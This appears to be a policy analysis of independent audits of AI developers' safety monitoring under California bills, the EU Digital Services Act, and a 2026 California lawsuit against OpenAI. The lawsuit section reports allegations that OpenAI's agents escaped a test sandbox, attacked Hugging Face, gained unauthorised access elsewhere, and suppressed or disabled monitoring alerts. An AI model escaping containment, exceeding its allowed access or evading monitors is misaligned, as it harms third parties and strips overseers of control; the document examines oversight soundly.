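The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill's main safety duties and kept its own promises. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against harms such as mass-casualty weapons, and to re-examine those safeguards every year. If a company had stopped reading its weapons-related flags, an auditor could have found a lack of reasonable care even if the company had never promised to read them. The auditor would also have had to assess the company's internal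 controls, including whether senior staff had the power to make others comply.

The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report and sent the same version to the Attorney General, who could then have demanded the unredacted report. Developers would also have had to write their safety protocols in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. That would have made it harder to promise only "human review", as OpenAI does in its framework under SB 53.

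The timetable was flawed because the audits were due to start a year before the deadline for a state agency to issue binding rules for auditors, which was 1 January 2027. Until the agency issued those rules, auditors would have had to rely on "best practices for auditors", and few existed in the field.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and they recommended more outside scrutiny of developers.

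### How SB 53 gained an audit and lost it

SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee. In its analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill left out the experts' advice on outside assessment. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add audits. The committee then approved the bill 9–0 despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

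From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to answer two questions:

- Had the developer substantially complied with its own safety protocol over the past year, and if not, where had it failed?
- Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?

The question about clarity could have been the more useful one for monitoring. OpenAI did not concede that its wording was ambiguous until The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the July draft, an auditor would have checked for ambiguous wording every year and recorded it. The draft set no specific penalty for unclear wording, but a developer that received the same criticism three years in a row would have found it hard to claim the problem was an oversight.

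The developer had to give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the assessment. If the developer had promised to review flags, this would presumably include case files and staffing records. The audit team needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor had to send the Attorney General a "high-level summary" that fairly presented the outcome. The full report stayed with the developer, which had to keep it for five years. An auditor who broke the rules faced a penalty of at most $10,000, which is small compared with what a large developer might pay for an audit.

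Lawmakers probably removed the audit clause on 29 August. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September, reported that they had removed it in amendments the previous Friday. The legislative record fits that date. A California Legislature analysis of an intermediate draft includes the higher revenue threshold of $500 million but still uses the July term "safety and security protocol". The final text, dated 5 September, calls the document a frontier AI framework. This suggests that lawmakers weakened the bill in at least two rounds and removed the audits in the earlier one.

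The California Legislature (2025) listed the removal of the audit requirement first among 13 recent changes in its analysis of the final text for the Assembly's vote. The Assembly passed SB 53 without the requirement on 12 September, 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

Lawmakers made these changes to satisfy opponents, but it is less clear who asked them to remove the audits. Trade groups wrote the letters in the committee's July analysis before the audit clause was added, and their September letter after it was removed. Transformer reported that companies mostly argued against the bill in Wiener's office, where they complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. OpenAI had also asked Newsom in August to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed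 the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That arrangement might have let OpenAI avoid the audits even if they had stayed in the bill.

The same summer that SB 53 lost its audits, amendments to SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, cut independent audits of whether the platforms complied. Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group, withdrew its support from SB 243 partly for that reason.

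### What developers must still disclose

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, retains two provisions on outside assessment. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Neither provision requires the developer to hire an outside assessor, and a developer that involved none could comply with the second by saying so.

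A developer can commit to more by adding a promise of yearly monitoring audits to its framework, but it can later delete the promise.

Under the July draft, a developer that chose to have an outside review would have had to disclose publicly how much access it gave the assessor before release, whether the assessor was independent, and what limits it placed on the assessor's freedom to talk. The final law lets a developer report that "external experts" took part without disclosing that it had forbidden them to publish.

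The July version of the bill also barred contracts that would stop companies working on catastrophic risk from reporting violations to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September that removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions left auditors unprotected. An auditor hired voluntarily might therefore find that nobody reads a developer's weapons flags, tell the Attorney General, and be sued for breach of contract.

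### Other state bills

New York's RAISE Act, the closest equivalent to SB 53, does not require audits either, although an earlier version did. In July 2025 the Californian committee cited that version and called its audit requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. By September the committee no longer listed audits as a difference, even though SB 53 had just lost its own audit requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

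California's legislature returned to AI auditing in 2026 with SB 813. The Senate had passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered it on 1 July. The version before the committee would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to a letter from BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the instructions for the state to develop safety standards.

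### Are there enough auditors?

The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 because of the shortage of auditors. It also argued that governments should help create useful markets that would not develop by themselves. Companies have little reason to train AI auditors while nobody has to hire one, so a firm date gives them a reason to start.

Much of the evidence for a shortage of auditors comes from the separate market for auditing automated decision tools, such as those that help to choose job applicants or tenants. Only a handful of companies audited these tools in August 2025, according to Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*. Many businesses make such tools, whereas SB 53 covers far fewer companies. Transformer named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of companies above the law's revenue threshold. Five or six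 competent teams might be enough to audit all the companies covered.

Those teams would still be hard to assemble. An auditor of misuse monitoring has to understand classifiers, know how users disguise dangerous requests, and be able to test whether a company's records are complete. Many people with these skills work for the developers or hope to. A shortage may therefore lead to audits by people too close to the company, rather than to no audits.

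The July draft's four-year delay was longer than this problem required. It would have left developers to check themselves until 2030, while AI advanced rapidly. Lawmakers could have started in 2027 with a smaller audit that checked only a few written promises, then widened it as auditors gained experience.

### Do auditors need better standards?

In August 2025, BSA objected to other California bills, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. Members of the public had raised similar concerns about the governor's expert report, and added that evaluators had trouble accessing the systems they were supposed to examine.

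Poor access is an argument for a legal duty, because an auditor with a right to see the records doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The lack of standards matters less when a developer has made a specific promise, because the auditor can use the promise as the standard. If a developer promises that a person will read every serious flag within a day, for example, the auditor could choose 200 at random from last year's list of 10,000 serious flags and check whether someone read each one in time.

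If all 200 were on time, the auditor could be about 95% confident that no more than 1.5% of the full list, or 150 flags, were late. If the list is complete, that is good evidence that the review process operates as described, but not that the monitoring is effective.

Auditors do not yet have a standard for judging effectiveness. Experts have not agreed on an acceptable miss rate, and it would be odd to apply the same rate to bioweapons and spam. BSA's objection is fairly strong against SB 1047, under which auditors would have had to judge "reasonable care". It is weaker against the July draft of SB 53, but that draft avoided the objection by giving auditors an easier question to answer. Even without a pass mark, an auditor could usefully test effectiveness, for example by reporting the miss rate in a seeded test and leaving the regulator to decide whether it is too high.

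Auditors also need rules, which a state agency would have written under SB 1047. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and meet minimum standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). BSA's position is awkward because it criticised audits in 2025 for lacking standards, then in 2026 welcomed the removal of SB 813's plan for the state to develop safety standards. BSA could reasonably reply that it wants standards from industry or international bodies, but then the lack of standards is a reason to set those bodies a deadline.

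BSA recommends impact assessments and risk management programmes instead of audits. These can help a company notice its own problems, but the company usually carries them out itself, so a regulator who doubts the company's account of its monitoring would gain little from them.

### Cost and trade secrets

CTA (2025), which represents consumer technology companies, warned that a proposed audit requirement in a health bill, SB 503, would add significant costs. Audits could also add significant costs for frontier developers, whose engineers would have to spend time explaining systems and retrieving records. Those engineers may be the same people who would otherwise improve the classifiers.

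The cost is easier to bear when the law covers only large companies. If an audit cost $5 million, an invented but fairly high figure, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Miller also reports a worry that audits could delay or stop new products. That worry applies to audits a company must pass before release. Under the July draft, the auditor would have reviewed the previous year, and a developer could have released models without waiting for the audit.

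Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because an auditor who sees exactly how a classifier works could leak information that helps competitors or people trying to evade it. The July draft offered strong protection. The developer would have kept the full report, and the Attorney General would have received a summary exempt from the state's public records law. The public would have seen only anonymous, combined results once a year.

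If an auditor had found that one developer ignored its bioweapons flags for months, this protection would have kept customers from learning which developer it was. The Attorney General would have known and could have subpoenaed the full report, so the clause would have helped enforcement much more than public scrutiny. SB 1047 would instead have required developers to publish the report with secrets removed.

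Auditors need to read some users' conversations to check flags properly. Neither bill's audit clause specified how they should handle those conversations, so privacy would need separate rules. A contract could require auditors to work on the developer's own computers and forbid them to copy files, much as OpenAI restricts its reviewers.

### What self-certification leaves out

The committee defended its clause by comparing developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The comparison fits monitoring because a company knows how many flags it left unread and the state does not. Transformer wrote that without audits, catching a violation would depend "almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up".

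That slightly overstates the problem, since victims and watchdog groups also expose failures, but neither would probably notice a neglected review queue. With a yearly audit, someone outside the company would at least ask to see the queue every year. The audit would also give the Attorney General evidence that a company is complying, which whistleblowers are unlikely to provide.

Audits can also help developers. The expert group argued that verified safety practices might reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits and would help it compete with less careful rivals. A developer that spends heavily on human review currently has no good way to prove that it does.

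However, what the committee wrote differs from what the experts recommended. In the passages the committee quoted, the experts praised outside evaluation for its independence, which they defined as a lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". They treated contractors hired by developers as a separate category. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has this kind of entanglement. SB 1047 had the same weakness, as does the European law.

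### How Europe's platform audits work

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. These companies must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Platforms must also handle users' reports of illegal content and explain their decisions to remove posts. This work is similar to monitoring AI models for misuse, since both involve classifiers, queues of flagged material and human reviewers.

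Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the relevant chapter of the Act and the commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. The auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

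The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and must answer the auditor's questions. An auditor can therefore visit the moderation team and interview reviewers, which the AI Office cannot do under its powers over models.

The process after the examination runs as follows:

1. The auditor writes a report with an overall opinion, which is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor could not examine something or reach a view on it, the report must explain why.
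2. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable for them.
3. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the company adopts an "audit implementation report", in which it describes what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must justify this and set out any alternative measures.
4. The company sends both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential or sensitive information from the public version.

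| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | From 2026 | From 2030 | None | Yes |
| Criteria | The bill's safety duties | The developer's own protocol, including its clarity | None | The Act's duties and codes the company has joined |
| Who hires the auditor | Developer | Developer | Nobody need do so | Platform or search engine |
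| What the authorities get | Redacted report, full one on request | Summary | The developer's own account of outside involvement | Full report |
| What the public gets | Redacted report | Anonymous combined results | The developer's own account of outside involvement | Report with redactions |

### What the European experience suggests

Large platforms in Europe found auditors despite the shortage. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the first audit reports became public in late November 2024. Large accountancy firms carried out many of the audits. EY audited Meta's and Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired the consultancy FTI, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing AI. The platforms found auditors for a new kind of audit within about a year of their duties taking effect, so California's four-year delay looks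 longer than necessary.

Finding an auditor is easier than ensuring that the audit is good. Accountancy firms have long tested whether companies follow their own procedures, but they have much less experience judging whether a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers. The Act requires "effective" measures without setting a numerical threshold, so auditors have to decide what counts as effective. Two competent firms could reach different opinions about the same platform, and a company might prefer the more lenient firm.

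*Taming the few*, a 2021 article by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argued before the law took effect that auditors who depend on a small number of very large customers risk being captured by them. The Act's limits on auditors' other services and on result-based fees reduce that risk but do not remove it, because a firm that gives a harsh opinion this year may lose the contract next year. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the companies.

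The overall opinion is also a crude measure, because under the Commission's detailed audit rules, one negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. A company that failed to keep a proper archive of its advertisements could get the same overall result as one that ignored reports of terrorist content. Readers have to look at the conclusion on each duty, because the number of platforms that "failed" would indicate little about how well they moderate.

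Audits also did not prompt the first case that ended in a fine. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, months before the first auditors had to report. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and the obstacles it created for researchers. Outsiders could notice all three problems by using the site or asking for data. Audits should be most valuable for finding failures that outsiders cannot see, such as a neglected review queue, and the X case did not test this.

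### What an audit of ChatGPT would cover

The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first prominent chatbot to fall under these rules in its own right. Audits can also cover chatbots built into designated services. For example, X's auditor can examine the risks of Grok. Claude has not been designated, and ChatGPT's designation does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

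An audit of ChatGPT would focus on how OpenAI assesses and reduces large-scale risks. It would not normally check whether OpenAI handles reports of illegal content or explains its bans under the rules for platforms, because search engines have fewer duties than social networks. The Act's list of risks includes illegal content and harm to elections, public security, public health, children and users' mental health. Misuse of ChatGPT for weapons could count as a risk to public security, and OpenAI's monitoring would be one of its measures against that misuse.

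The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI could argue that the audit should cover only its web search. That could leave out a conversation in which a user asks for help with a nerve agent, because ChatGPT may answer without searching. The argument would be much weaker if the designation describes ChatGPT as a single service, because the same classifiers and reviewers presumably handle conversations with and without search.

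Because the Act requires "effective" measures, an auditor should check whether the measures work, not only whether staff followed procedures. The Tumbler Ridge case is an obvious reason to test whether OpenAI catches banned users who return. The auditor could ask how many second accounts OpenAI found last year and how it found them, then try to open new accounts after a ban.

The public may wait 19 months after designation to read the first audit, because the duties apply after four months, the audit can take another year, and OpenAI then has up to three months to publish it. The AI Office could use the published report in its own work on models even if OpenAI refused to let it use confidential information gathered under the Digital Services Act. If the auditor wrote that reviewers had fallen behind on serious flags, the Office could cite that finding when requesting the monthly figures under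 Article 91.

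## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over failures of monitoring

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that the company assured the public it was closely watching its most powerful models during testing, then failed to notice when they escaped and attacked another company. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing them internally, so the case is not about customers misusing a released product.

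The case still matters for misuse monitoring because a regulator is trying to prove in court that a developer's monitoring fell short of its public assurances. No court has ruled on any of the claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges the facts "based on information and belief", meaning that the state's lawyers believe them but do not know them at first hand.

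### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure how well they hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. To contain them, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they did this because they inferred that the site might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

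The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, while early reports said it took hours. The difference matters because staff who check their alerts once a day could easily miss a six-hour attack, but would have at least two chances to catch one that lasted sixty hours. The state counts roughly 700 attacking agents and 17,600 actions, or nearly five actions a minute, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

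Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face described the breach publicly on 16 July. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Some official statements don't clearly distinguish testing a model from releasing it. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. Sol, OpenAI's flagship, was also part of the internal test.

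### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly something that harms the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53. That statute could still matter in the case, because a practice that breaks another law can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

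KQED's July article explains part of the difficulty with SB 53. When a model escapes its developer's control, the developer has to report the escape only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported any injury from the attack on Hugging Face. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That last point probably goes too far. The exclusion applies to a different kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it covers only deception that happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The state alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors, which might have given it an argument under SB 53. But the state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

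Bonta could also have sought SB 53's penalties for developers that break their own frameworks or make false statements, which do not depend on the reporting rule. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, but that might not have ruled out these claims, because the agents attacked without human direction.

The laws' wording suggests several reasons to prefer the older ones. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 does not make that document binding, because the company has a separate framework for that law. That argument would help much less against a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which can cover a misleading public statement in either document.

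Good faith, which can excuse a false statement under SB 53, also matters less under the older law. The state generally needs to show only that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on the statement.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech under the state's laws against unfair competition and false advertising. OpenAI's statements about how it supervises its tests are similar in that customers may care about them but cannot check them. OpenAI could reply that some of its safety publications contribute to a scientific debate and don't promote a product.

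### What the state alleges about monitoring

The table separates the state's claims from the evidence behind them and from OpenAI's public position. OpenAI's general reply to reporters about the lawsuit does not address each claim.

| Allegation | Evidence the state offers | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources | The introduction refers to signs but does not describe them | No specific reply |
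| OpenAI told the public that it tested models under strict control, with constant oversight and robust monitoring | OpenAI's public assurances and its Preparedness Framework | No specific reply; it says it has strengthened its safeguards since July |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's own account | In July it acknowledged a need to strengthen monitoring during internal testing |
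| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's office | Every major AI lab has identified this challenge |
| Agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | A report OpenAI published in October | It says it has been transparent about such problems |

"Ignored or missed" covers two failures. If monitoring software raised an alarm and staff ignored it, the software worked but the company did not operate the system properly. A timestamped alert with no response would be good evidence of that. If no alarm sounded, the monitoring was ineffective, and the state would have to find activity in the logs that should have triggered one. Ignored alarms would probably be worse for OpenAI, because they would show that it knew of the danger and continued testing.

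An escape that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July might be relevant. KQED reports that the company paused another unreleased model after the model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If this happened before the attack on Hugging Face, the state could call it a warning. OpenAI could reply that it caught and stopped the escape.

The claim about public assurances depends on their exact wording, which the complaint's introduction only paraphrases. OpenAI might be able to defend a claim of "constant oversight" by showing that monitoring software ran throughout the tests, even if no person was watching. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing. If OpenAI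 made this defense, the state would have to argue that an ordinary reader would expect "oversight" to mean that someone would notice an attack lasting days.

"Robust monitoring" sounds more like a claim about effectiveness, but it is also vaguer. Courts often treat general praise of a product as opinion rather than a statement of fact that could be false.

OpenAI itself said that it learned of the attack from the victim, so it can hardly dispute this. Learning of the attack that way is good evidence that its monitoring was ineffective on that occasion. As with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, a single failure does not show how often the monitoring works. But hundreds of agents took part in the attack over more than two days, so this failure is harder to excuse as an unlucky miss by a system that usually works.

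Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a CNBC report in which Bonta describes the 80 incidents as "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites". According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. These are serious allegations, but the number of incidents alone doesn't show whether the monitoring was bad. OpenAI's monitors mostly worked if they caught 70 of the 80 incidents within minutes, but missed most of them if outsiders reported 70 or OpenAI found them only when it searched old logs after July.

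Boone writes that OpenAI discovered in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The complaint adds that OpenAI published research a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The October discovery helps the state argue that the danger continues, which it needs to show if it wants a court to order changes. It does not prove that OpenAI knew in July that its monitoring was weak.

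OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence, because other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's statements accurate, and a well-known danger is easier to foresee. It is more persuasive as a policy argument. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such escapes, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had none. If a state sues the companies that disclose incidents, others may disclose less. Bonta's answer is that OpenAI disclosed too little, and part of the complaint concerns how the company responded to his investigators.

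### How the state gets its evidence

California's Attorney General can use investigative subpoenas to demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and can ask a judge to enforce them if a company refuses. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September, Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation into the attack. The office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, alleging that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply".

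According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over a little publicly available information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. If that is right, the documents would do little to settle the claims about monitoring. An email to an affected company shows what OpenAI told that company, while internal alerts, staff messages and logs would show when OpenAI's monitoring first detected something and who responded.

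OpenAI disputes that it was obstructive. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information. OpenAI did tell the office about more than 80 incidents, a figure that became central to the lawsuit. It could also argue that 47 days was a short time to assemble records of 80 incidents, or that unredacted descriptions of security flaws would be dangerous if they leaked. The state says in its complaint that it needed details of all the incidents OpenAI knew about, and that OpenAI refused to provide them.

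The state also argues that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. This is a reasonable ground to ask a court to force disclosure, but it is not evidence that the undisclosed incidents involved poor monitoring.

By late August, fifteen Republican attorneys general from other states had already written to OpenAI demanding that it preserve all documents, data and communications that might be relevant to the attack. Forkast reports that Iowa's attorney general led the group and that the letter warned of sanctions if OpenAI failed to keep evidence. According to Pennsylvania's Attorney General, the letter also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct and to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe. Forkast gives the number of attorneys general as fifteen but names sixteen states, including Arkansas,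 which is not on Pennsylvania's list.

A company that deletes relevant records after receiving a preservation demand will struggle to claim it did not know they mattered, though the demand does not entitle the states to see any records. This could decide a case about monitoring, since companies routinely delete old logs. The demand gives the states something like the AI Office's power to order a company to keep data, although it comes from parties who may sue rather than from a supervisor.

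Alabama went further by issuing a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. The state wants documents to determine whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI gives Alabama and California different accounts of the same alert, and the two states share those accounts, either could use the contradiction against OpenAI.

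Now that California has sued, it can also use discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. Its lawyers can demand internal records, send OpenAI written questions, question employees under oath, and ask to inspect or test physical and electronic evidence. This gives California some access that SB 53 does not. If OpenAI disobeys a court's discovery order, the judge can fine it or, in serious cases, treat a disputed fact as proven.

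The most useful request for the monitoring claims would be for a timeline of each of the 80 incidents, showing when the agent left its sandbox, when an alarm first went off, when a person read the alarm and when testing stopped. Engineers could explain under oath why they set an alarm threshold at a particular level. OpenAI is likely to resist some of this. Communications with its lawyers are normally privileged, and the privilege may also cover parts of any internal investigation they directed. A judge may also seal technical details, so the public could learn much less than the state does.

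User privacy should be a smaller obstacle here than in a case about misuse, because the main records cover OpenAI's own agents. If California sued a developer for failing to notice customers who asked about nerve agents, the state's requests for records would involve private conversations, and the developer could oppose them on its users' behalf. A win for the state in this case would not settle how much of those conversations a court would let it see.

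### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

Bonta's office already had an agreement with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it completed a restructuring that gave its business a more conventional corporate form. California could object because it supervises charitable assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an 18-month investigation, followed by concessions that included OpenAI agreeing to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

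Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, calls the agreement binding and says it required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. The defendants in the state's lawsuit are the two organisations from the new structure, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC.

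The committee's records could be important evidence. If its members had read about earlier escapes and let testing continue, the state could argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards were failing. If nobody had told them, that would suggest warnings were not reaching the people responsible for safety. The committee's existence alone is weak evidence of monitoring, since a committee can only review the information that staff give it.

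It is less clear whether the attack broke the agreement. A duty to review each model would be easiest to apply before a release, and at least one of the models in the attack was still in development. The complaint's caption does not list a claim for breach of the agreement. The commitments may matter more as background, because they make it hard for OpenAI to claim it did not know California cared about its security practices. They are also somewhat awkward for Bonta, who accepted OpenAI's safety promises less than a year before the attack.

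### What a court could order

The state is asking for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and abatement (removal of the cause of the nuisance). It also wants civil penalties and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the practices that Bonta considers illegal.

| | This lawsuit | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 for each defendant | $1 million |
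| Order to change practices | Injunction and abatement | None in the penalty section |
| Surrender of profits | The state seeks it | None in the penalty section |
| Statements it can reach | Business statements likely to mislead the public | Statements about catastrophic risk or following the framework |
| Good faith | Generally no defence | Excuses a false statement if it was also reasonable |

The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would depend on how the court counts violations. With two defendants, 80 violations would bring at most $400,000 in total, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be large if the court counts misleading statements or the people they reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted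 individual communications and set a penalty of $1,250 for each violation.

In a hypothetical case, a judge finds that OpenAI made one misleading statement about its monitoring and that 100,000 Californians read it. The maximum penalty for the two defendants together would be $500 million if each reading counted as a violation, or $5,000 if the statement counted once. The judge would also consider how serious the violations were and how much the defendants could afford, so the actual penalty could be well below either maximum. Profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI does not sell its tests, and a court would have to estimate how much the company gained by testing less carefully.

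An injunction would probably do more to improve monitoring. A judge could order OpenAI to keep test logs for a fixed period, have staff ready to respond to alarms at all hours, or report every escape to the state within days. A company that breaks such an order can be held in contempt of court. However, an order about internal testing would not require OpenAI to improve how it monitors for misuse by customers.

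Abatement can also be expensive. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case that ten California cities and counties had brought over lead paint in homes. Lead paint fits nuisance law more easily, because it stays on the wall and harms people until someone removes it. OpenAI can argue that the attack ended in July. The state answers that the nuisance is the unsafe testing, which continues to threaten any computer connected to the internet.

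### What the state still has to prove

To show deception, the state must identify what OpenAI said about monitoring its tests and establish that the statement was likely to mislead people when OpenAI made it, so it needs records from before the attack. If OpenAI published an assurance in March, when its monitoring was working well, the attack in July would not make that assurance false, although failing to correct it after the attack might be misleading.

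The claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair depends less on any promise than the claim that they were deceptive. The state could argue that it was unreasonable to remove the filters from models that were good at hacking without making sure that someone would notice an escape. This claim matters for monitoring more generally because a company cannot avoid it just by making no promises. OpenAI can reply that developers need to test hacking ability to find out how dangerous a model is, and that such a test is useless if the model refuses to hack. The state could accept the need for these tests and object only to running them without good enough containment and monitoring.

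To prove public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights. One company clearly suffered an attack, but it will be harder to prove that OpenAI's testing endangers a considerable number of people. The alleged attacks on widely used code would help if the state can establish what happened in each one. OpenAI may say that the safeguards it has added since July have ended any danger. In September it announced a pause in training its most capable models, though the complaint notes that the pause ended on 1 October.

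The state has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its account is more likely than not to be true. A judge, not a jury, normally decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law.

In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This accusation is unproven. OpenAI normally has 30 days after it receives the complaint to respond, so it need not formally answer before mid-December. It could first ask the judge to dismiss some claims by arguing that they would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The two sides could also settle, and OpenAI might then accept new monitoring duties without a court deciding whether its old monitoring matched what it had told the public.

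## What outside reviewers have been able to check so far

California is still trying to get OpenAI's internal records of the July attack on Hugging Face. Three outside researchers read many of those records within weeks because OpenAI invited them to. Two work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. They investigated AI agents rather than customers, but their terms of access would matter just as much in a review of misuse monitoring.

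### METR's investigation at OpenAI

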